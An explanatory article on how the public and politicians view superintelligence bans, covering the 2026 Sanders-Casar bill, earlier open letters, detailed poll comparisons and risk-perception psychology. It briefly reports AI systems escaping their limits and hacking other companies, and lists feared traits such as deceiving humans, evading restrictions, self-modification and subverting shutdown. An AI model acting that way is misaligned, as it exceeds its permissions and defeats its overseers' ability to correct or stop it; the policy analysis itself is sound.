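# Public perception of superintelligence policy and why proposals are dismissed as unrealistic or ideological

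## What superintelligence policy proposes and the three ways it is dismissed

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence policy means any proposal to prohibit, pause, license or otherwise limit its development. Campaigners have made such proposals in open letters since 2023, and the United States Congress has had a bill on the subject since September 2026. Supporters argue mainly from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They also argue from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Opponents often call the proposals unrealistic or ideological, labels that cover at least three different objections. People on both sides also disagree, often without noticing, about what "superintelligence" refers to.

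### One word, several meanings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term common in academia with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify because it excels in only one domain. A system that only equals a competent professional at everything doesn't qualify either, and most people in the field would call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Political reporters also tend to place superintelligence above AGI. For example, Allison Mollenkamp, in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), described it as AI that surpasses both current models and AGI.

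Companies also use the word as a brand. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In 2025, Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. This branding presents superintelligence as a product that customers will want, so someone who knows the word only from these companies could reasonably wonder why anybody would ban the technology.

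President Trump has used the term most broadly. On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). According to Roll Call, the reason was that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". If all AI is called superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence would also cover spam filters, which nobody has proposed banning.

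A legal definition is harder to write, because a prosecutor may have to prove that a particular system meets it. The sponsors of the congressional bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, changed theirs within three weeks. Their one-page summary from September 3, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A machine that only matches people is not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, so this wording would have banned AGI too. By September 23, the bill's text had raised the threshold to systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

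That is closer to the research term, though "most" is weaker than "virtually all" and the system need not outperform humans by much. Neither wording specifies whether "human" means an average person or the best living expert, and current models can compare very differently with the two. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had this sort of difficulty in mind when he responded on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called the proposal naive about the complexities of benchmarking, the measurement of AI ability by standard tests.

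The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how the system compares with people.

### From open letters to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (quoted in a 2026 bill draft from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office). The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs did not agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The labs did not pause, even though more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists had signed the letter, among them Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders,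 Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also from Sanders' office.

In May 2023, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, followed with the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't propose a way to reduce that risk, which is presumably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it.

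In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second call, which, unlike the first, proposed a remedy. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it along with people from across the political spectrum. The statement gave no test for either condition and named nobody to judge whether they had been met.

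In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, and the draft quoted both the 2023 letter and the 2025 call in its findings. On September 3, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and they released its text on September 23. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent cases in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their limits and hacked other companies. It also cited promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their systems advanced beyond their ability to operate them safely, along with a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. The sponsors could therefore present a compulsory pause as a way to hold the companies to these commitments.

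The demands had grown considerably in three and a half years. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. The 2025 call had no time limit but set conditions for ending the prohibition. The Act's ban on superintelligence is permanent, and Marcus objected that only another act of Congress could undo it. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy once they demonstrate to a capable independent authority that they can control and oversee them. Such rules are mandatory standards, which are binding safety rules that allow development to continue if the developer meets them. Both approaches would stop an unsafe system, but if someone showed that a superintelligent system was safe, mandatory standards would allow it, while the Act would still ban it until Congress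 changed the law.

### What the Act contains

The bill's headline ban forbids anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. A second ban, which may matter sooner, covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. According to Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill writing in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that made it. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others are the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

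Schlangen points out that the sponsors, in their own press release, credit today's models with two of these abilities, hacking and automated research. If so, the Act would apparently outlaw systems that the leading companies already run, since one trait is enough under its rule. Casar has correctly said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, since most are nowhere near this level. Still, a reader going by the title would expect a law about future AI.

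The pause is a separate measure that, according to Stan, applies to systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Regulators like such thresholds because a company can calculate the number before training starts, when there is no system to test yet. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above it, so the threshold is roughly at the level of the best models of 2023. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Because there is no end date, an administration could extend the pause indefinitely by never staffing the department.

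Once the department is running, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from it. Companies would submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. A board of experts would advise the officials. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence that is discovered. It would work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence.

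People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence that Sanders and Casar compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prosecutors could charge reckless violations as well as intentional ones. For companies, the sponsors proposed what they call the "corporate death penalty", which in law usually means that the state revokes a company's charter and dissolves it.

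Cappelletti noted that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar later proposed a smaller "skinny bill", in November 2026, against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He suggested that it might attract some Republicans.

### Three objections inside one phrase

"Unrealistic" can describe the danger or the remedy. "Ideological" usually describes the people. A critic who uses either word might mean any of the following:

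- The danger is implausible: "Software taking over the world is a film plot, and nobody has shown how it would happen."
- The remedy is infeasible: "You can't define the thing, you can't inspect every data center, and China won't stop."
- The advocates' motives are suspect: "These people wanted control of the tech industry long before they discovered extinction."

Each dismissal has to be judged on different evidence. Whether the danger is plausible depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. Whether a proposal is feasible depends on how its terms are defined, whether compliance can be inspected, what foreign governments do and whether it can win enough votes. Evidence about motives comes from people's financial interests, careers and earlier positions. It cannot settle the other two questions, because a self-interested person may still be right, but it is relevant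 because most people cannot check technical claims about AI for themselves and have to decide whom to believe.

Many people hold one of these views without the others. Marcus opposes the ban because he thinks a permanent, unilateral one would leave the United States behind, but he praises the sponsors' effort, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but declined to endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, so he objects only to pausing alone.

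People can also suspect the motives behind a proposal without doubting the technology. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said the same day that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders questioned Trump's motives in turn, telling Cappelletti that Trump was mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown. A computer scientist who thinks that machines will never reach superintelligence could still consider Sanders sincere and the ban enforceable, since nobody could build what it prohibits.

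A bill described as infeasible may be unable to pass, unenforceable once passed, or enforceable but harmful. Poor odds in one Congress are evidence only that it can't pass.

### Whose judgment

The general public, elected officials, and commentators and experts dismiss or accept these proposals in different ways, and the evidence of their views differs too. Polls record the public's views, but most people have never read a bill on the subject, so their answers depend partly on the question. Officials express their positions through bills, votes and statements, but a legislator may privately think a measure is sensible and still oppose it because of the party or donors, or because it cannot pass. Commentators and experts explain their reasons at length, but they are a small, self-selected group.

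Opinion is divided within each of these groups. Among officials, Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", far short of a ban. Among experts, some employees of the companies that the Act would restrain endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally. Congress's inaction does not mean that voters find the idea silly, nor does a favorable poll mean that Congress will act.

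### Framing, salience and near-term harms

Framing means presenting an issue through a chosen aspect, which can change how people judge it. In the classic 1981 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a safe and a risky program against a disease that threatened 600 lives. They found that 72 percent chose the safe program when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22 percent chose the same program when it was described as letting 400 people die.

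Political framing is usually looser, because speakers emphasize different features of the situation. Sanders describes a car racing towards a cliff, where the only sane response is to brake, while Trump describes a race against China in which slowing down means losing. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". His framing requires listeners to accept the least, since they can agree that food trucks and AI companies both need inspectors without believing anything about extinction.

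Salience is how highly people rank an issue against others, as distinct from which side they take. A voter can favor a ban on superintelligence and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries, so that support gives politicians little reason to act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders evidently believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, which is a bet on salience as much as on opinion. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates seem to be making a similar bet, since they rushed out their own AI proposals in September.

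Near-term harms are harms from AI that are already happening or expected soon, such as job loss, harm to children, or the effects of data centers on nearby communities. They compete with existential risk for attention, but they also attract allies to efforts to address it. Marcus complained that the Act focuses on hypothetical future risks to the exclusion of current ones. This is a mild form of the distraction thesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from near-term harms. The March data center bill combined the two concerns. Its moratorium would have stopped construction that many communities resent over issues such as power, water and noise, and its findings quoted the calls to pause AI and prohibit superintelligence. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose the data centers, and a resident can join them over an electricity bill without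 having any view about superintelligence.

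## What polls show and how the wording changes the answer

Most Americans approve of limits on superintelligence when pollsters describe them. In the autumn of 2026, large majorities said that AI was developing too fast, that they worried about it as a threat to human survival, and that AI companies should have to meet safety standards. Support for stopping development varies much more. Between June and September 2026 it ranged from 21 to 68 percent, mostly depending on what else respondents could choose.

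### The autumn 2026 polls

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, ran the poll that most directly tested support for the Sanders-Casar bill. It surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Sixty-eight percent supported a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent prohibition on superintelligence, and 25 percent opposed it. The result came out on September 9, two weeks before the bill's text, so respondents were judging a short description. The proposal also combined two policies, so voters who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. At that point Sanders and Casar still defined superintelligence as AI that could match or exceed people, which is probably broader than what most voters picture.

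In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar result from another September poll.

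But the 73 percent doesn't measure belief in rogue superintelligence. Because the question says "could potentially", someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing it. A person who fears terrorists with an AI-designed virus can be very concerned about human survival without having thought about losing control of AI.

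Quinnipiac then offered four options for what AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) also preferred slowing development to stopping it, although most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

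The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Of those adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press reported that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a poll earlier in September, half of the voters surveyed also said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

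An October survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, used the word "superintelligent" and found that over half of voters opposed companies building such systems (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). That majority is smaller than the 68 percent for the bill.

These polls contain less about motives. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but this isn't evidence that people trust the campaigners who want to restrain those companies.

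### A ban, mandatory standards or nothing

The best evidence on what people would choose instead of a ban comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. The institute (AIPI) used forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between two stated options, though they could also answer "not sure". It described three policies and paired each with the others. The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

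- **No regulation:** Users bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models face no new rules.
- **Mandatory standards:** Companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. The questionnaire called these "regulatory guardrails".
- **Ban:** Building systems more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe.

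Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Asked to choose between standards and the ban, they preferred standards by 66 to 21, with 13 percent unsure.

The same people answered all three questions. Sixty-three percent chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it over standards, so at least 42 percent (63 − 21) made the first choice but not the second. If these people had an opinion on both questions and their preferences are consistent, they rank standards first, the ban second and no regulation last.

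Some of the 42 percent may have been unsure whether they preferred standards or the ban. If all 13 percent who were unsure had picked the ban over no regulation, then at least 42 − 13 = 29 percent chose standards over the ban. If none of them had, the minimum is the full 42 percent. The minimum is likely nearer 42 than 29, because 19 percent were also unsure about the ban against no regulation, and many of the same people were probably unsure both times.

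Voters' first choices are clearer. At most 21 percent rank the ban first, and at most 8 percent rank no regulation first. Because 78 percent chose standards over no regulation and 66 percent chose them over the ban, at least 44 percent (78 + 66 − 100) must have chosen standards both times, and so rank them first. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports an earlier poll that gave voters four approaches at once, from a pause to letting companies develop freely. In that poll, 80 percent chose mandated safety measures with a government board to certify new models.

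Campaigners who quote the 63 percent as support for a ban are therefore overreading it. AIPI says the result looks more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative". The 66 to 21 result doesn't show approval for building superintelligence either. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. If no company can do that, the condition amounts to a ban. The standards option didn't specify what would happen to a company that couldn't meet the standards, so respondents could imagine rules as strict or as loose as they liked.

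AIPI's ban was also temporary, so it was closer to the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill than to the bill's permanent prohibition. None of AIPI's pairings included a permanent ban.

| Pollster | What respondents could choose | Share choosing a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Support or oppose a pause plus a permanent superintelligence ban | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
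| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options on pace, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

The four questions didn't all describe the same stop or sample the same people, so the wording of the alternatives can't explain all of the spread in support. AIPI's two questions are the cleanest comparison because AIPI asked the same people both questions and described the ban almost identically. Support for the ban fell by 42 points between them when the alternative changed.

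### What inflates stated support

People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, especially if they haven't thought much about the subject. The Pew Research Center once tested this with the claim that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. Fifty-five percent agreed with it as a statement, but only 33 percent chose it when the alternative was that diplomacy is the best way. AIPI got its highest numbers by asking people whether they agreed with a statement. Besides the 82 percent on smarter-than-human AI, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84 percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That last item combines two claims, so someone who doubts the risk but likes the idea of Congress addressing it can't express both views in one answer.

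Sponsors also choose the wording, and both the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and the Future of Life Institute had reason to want results that supported their positions. AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) discloses that the institute aims to persuade the public and policymakers that superintelligence poses catastrophic risks, and that it has a sister organization that does advocacy. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the open letters, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove safety.

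AIPI's interest in the result doesn't make its numbers false, and it published its questionnaire, so anyone can check the wording for slant. The wording is somewhat slanted. According to AIPI's report, the central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the three options contain no counterargument to regulation. Voters read that standards would help prevent bioweapons, but not that having no regulation might speed up medical research or help the country compete with China, as its supporters would argue. This probably inflates the margins by which the other two options beat no regulation. It doesn't inflate support for the ban over standards, and the wording may even reduce that support, because only the description of standards mentioned specific dangers.

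Poll questions can also raise support by leaving out a policy's downsides. In early 2003, Pew found that 68 percent of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43 percent did if it meant thousands of American casualties. Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent still supported them. But slower development is a mild drawback for people who already think AI is moving too fast. Support was lower in AIPI questions that included critics' arguments about red tape and slower innovation, at 65 percent for a formal safety review and 59 percent for national security testing.

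A harder test would be to tell respondents what the Sanders-Casar bill could do to AI systems already in use. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51 percent of Americans said they used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Many would notice if the law took their tools away or kept them from improving.

Some people answer poll questions without having an opinion on the subject. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered a view on it. Few respondents have thought about a moratorium on training AI systems, so some are presumably making up their minds during the interview.

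Attitudes to AI in general are more settled than that. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes answers from 1,241 people whom the center interviewed in both February-March and June-July. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position and 0 no relationship. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, so their expectations were about as consistent as their reports of their own recent behavior, some of which will really have changed in four months. The center did not publish a correlation for opinions about regulation, and views on a specific ban are probably less stable.

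Many AI polls rely on opt-in panels, websites where people sign up to take surveys for small rewards. AIPI recruited its respondents through a company called Cint. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) at the University of Maryland used Cint and other suppliers for its February AI survey of 2,509 people. Pollsters weight these samples to match the population on things like age, education and past vote, but people who take surveys for rewards may differ in ways that weighting doesn't fix. Some click through without reading, so AIPI gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. AIPI's margin of error of 4.2 points covers only random variation, not these problems.

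AP-NORC and Annenberg use probability panels, which researchers recruit by inviting randomly selected people. Quinnipiac University Poll interviewers call random telephone numbers. These methods cost more, and some people still refuse to take part, but nobody can volunteer for the sample.

### What survives a change of wording

Polls using different sampling methods find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC put the share at 64 percent. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March and found 57 percent. Excluding the 15 percent who answered "not sure", the share was 67 percent.

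Majorities for binding rules are just as robust. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support never fell below 59 percent. In Annenberg's summer probability sample, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in August, 59 percent favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25 percent favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Rutgers question is fairer than AIPI's because it includes the best argument for minimal regulation.

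Hearing opposing arguments may not change people's views much either. In a University of Maryland survey about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, respondents judged arguments for and against before giving their view. Between 60 and 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. More people, 74 to 81 percent, found the supporting arguments convincing, including the risk of weapons getting out of control. After judging both sides, 74 percent wanted the United States to work toward the treaty. A superintelligence treaty might get less support, because weapons that kill on their own are easier to dislike than a smarter chatbot, but the arguments for and against it are similar.

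Answers about general feelings toward AI depend much more on wording. Although 57 percent of Blue Rose's respondents found the pace too fast, 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent were pessimistic. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent expected more good. When Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the country and offered a middle answer, 35 percent chose it and only 39 percent gave a negative answer.

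Poll results on China also vary with the wording, so supporters and opponents of a pause can each find one that favors their position. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy. But when AIPI asked voters to choose between giving developers freedom to innovate and keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" while maintaining a strategic advantage, 71 percent chose the latter.

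### High agreement and low priority

Public support moves politicians only if voters also consider the issue a priority, and few have long seen technology as one. Gallup has asked Americans for decades to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 usually only about 1 percent or fewer named technology of any kind.

AI probably became a more salient issue in 2026, though the evidence is mostly indirect. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, and angry people are more likely to act on an opinion. Semafor reported a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly 4 in 10 adults believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. When Quinnipiac asked about daily life, the share who saw more harm than good rose 11 points in a year to 55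 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It was 53 percent by September, so the year's later warnings about rogue AI agents had not raised it further.

These numbers show that people like AI less, but not that they consider it a more important issue than health care. Attention to AI hardly changed in the first half of the year. In Annenberg's surveys, 78 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in the spring and 76 percent in the summer. The share wanting more regulation rose from 65 to 68 percent, which is within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, and Ortutay and Sanders wrote that data centers had taken a prominent role in major races before the midterms. Salience has therefore risen most clearly for a local grievance,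 which can help a superintelligence ban only if voters connect the two.

In AIPI's survey, 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't measure how highly they rank it now. When pollsters at the magazine The Argument discussed what would make the issue decisive, one of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that it would take a crisis. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If AI is similar, low rankings today are weak evidence about how people would vote after a disaster.

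Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), the political scientist Matt Levendusky pointed out that a party could gain by convincing voters it had the right approach.

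### Outside the United States

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that Americans were among the more worried about AI. About half of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with 34 percent in the median country and 16 percent in South Korea. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the results are only a rough guide to views on superintelligence.

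British opinion on superintelligence resembles American opinion. In early 2025 YouGov ran a poll for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty percent of Britons favored outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 percent backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. As in AIPI's survey, most people supported a ban and even more supported a safety requirement. The same caution about sponsors applies. Polls of this kind are rarer outside the English-speaking world, and an international ban would depend heavily on China, where pollsters can't ask political questions freely.

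### Party, age and gender

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but how much more depends on the question.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Temporary ban rather than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 73% | 56% | 17 |
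| Pause plus permanent superintelligence ban (Common Dreams) | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until developers show control (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% | 1 |

The figures on serious risks come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and they are the only ones in the table without a Republican majority. AIPI called partisan differences "negligible" and reported that the widest gap in its study was 11 points, on export controls, but its topline results show a 17-point gap on the choice between the ban and no regulation. The parties agree closely on keeping AI under control, but those questions asked people only to agree or disagree and mentioned no tradeoffs.

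Part of the gap may reflect who is in power. In late 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56 percent to 45, and Rutgers reports that attitudes have since shifted along party lines. People asked whether the government has done too little may also be grading President Trump. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump, the gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, but still 65 points.

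The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes an academic poll in which 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict AI regulation. The pollsters reported that party had no significant effect after they controlled for other characteristics, including ideology. But ideology and party overlap so much in the United States that controlling for ideology removes much of what people mean by a partisan divide.

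The parties disagree more about international cooperation. In a May Fox News poll (2026), 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. AIPI found a gap of only 6 points when it asked about shared safety standards and compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. Supporters of an international ban would be wise to use AIPI's comparison, but their opponents will presumably use Fox's wording.

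Polls disagree on whether younger or older people are more worried about AI. AIPI found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Blue Rose also found younger people more optimistic. In a May survey by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, younger people were somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. AP-NORC instead found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. In Annenberg's poll, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. According to Gallup (2026), the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year.

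The polls that found young people relaxed all used opt-in panels, while those that found them worried all used probability samples. Sampling may not fully explain the difference, because the questions also varied and AIPI interviewed likely voters instead of all adults. But opt-in panels are known to represent young adults worse than any other group, so the probability samples are probably closer to the truth.

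The gender gap is more consistent. Women were less optimistic than men in Blue Rose's survey. In AIPI's survey, 65 percent of women were more concerned than excited, compared with 47 percent of men. That 18-point gap is twice the gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same question.

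## Why an unprecedented danger sounds like fiction and how a real incident changes that

People can tell a pollster that AI worries them and still find a machine takeover far-fetched. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but almost all of them, a quarter of the whole sample, left AI out of their top two issues. The obstacle for these voters is that they give AI low priority. Most of the other respondents didn't think extinction was likely.

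In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely but much more damaging than economic or ethical ones, and the experts thought existential risks less likely than the voters did. If people dismissed the danger mainly because they hadn't studied AI, the experts should have been more worried than the voters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that they can't determine from the survey whether the experts played down risks that their own work creates or the voters overreacted to frightening scenarios.

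Campaigners have looked to psychology to explain why their warnings have little lasting effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe several mental tendencies that they think make messages about extinction less effective. Experiments have documented these tendencies, but applying them to superintelligence is mostly conjecture. Showing that people are biased against these warnings also wouldn't show whether the danger is real.

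### Remembered examples

In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment they played a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the famous group as the larger one.

Later researchers have reproduced the names result. The evidence is weaker for a better-known experiment from the same paper, in which most participants thought that letters such as K come first in English words more often than third, supposedly because it is easier to recall words by their first letter. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in German in 1998, availability didn't predict people's estimates. The heuristic does fit some striking errors about risk. In a 1978 study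 by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people thought that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

By this argument, an AI takeover seems unlikely because nobody can remember one. This is conjecture, and availability could just as well have the opposite effect. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll found that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely, and people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning rated a Ford victory as more likely. Films such as *The Terminator* have made a machine uprising easy to imagine, so if ease of imagining were all that mattered, a takeover should seem probable to people who have seen them.

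Trippenbach and colleagues apply the heuristic mainly to harms that have already happened. They point out that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letters of 2023, and those for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news stories appeared about suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits their argument, but searches measure curiosity rather than how likely people think extinction is.

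### Distance from everyday life

Psychologists distinguish four kinds of psychological distance: an event can be far away in time, be far away in space, happen to other people, or be hypothetical. A takeover by future AI is distant in at least two of these ways.

The classic finding is that people think about distant things more abstractly. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to describe activities, such as reading a science fiction book, that they imagined doing either the next day or the next year. Students tended to describe next-day activities by their mechanics, such as turning pages, and next-year activities by their purpose, such as broadening their horizons. A 2015 meta-analysis by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues found a medium-sized effect across more than 200 experiments, though averages like this tend to be too high because journals are more likely to publish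 positive results.

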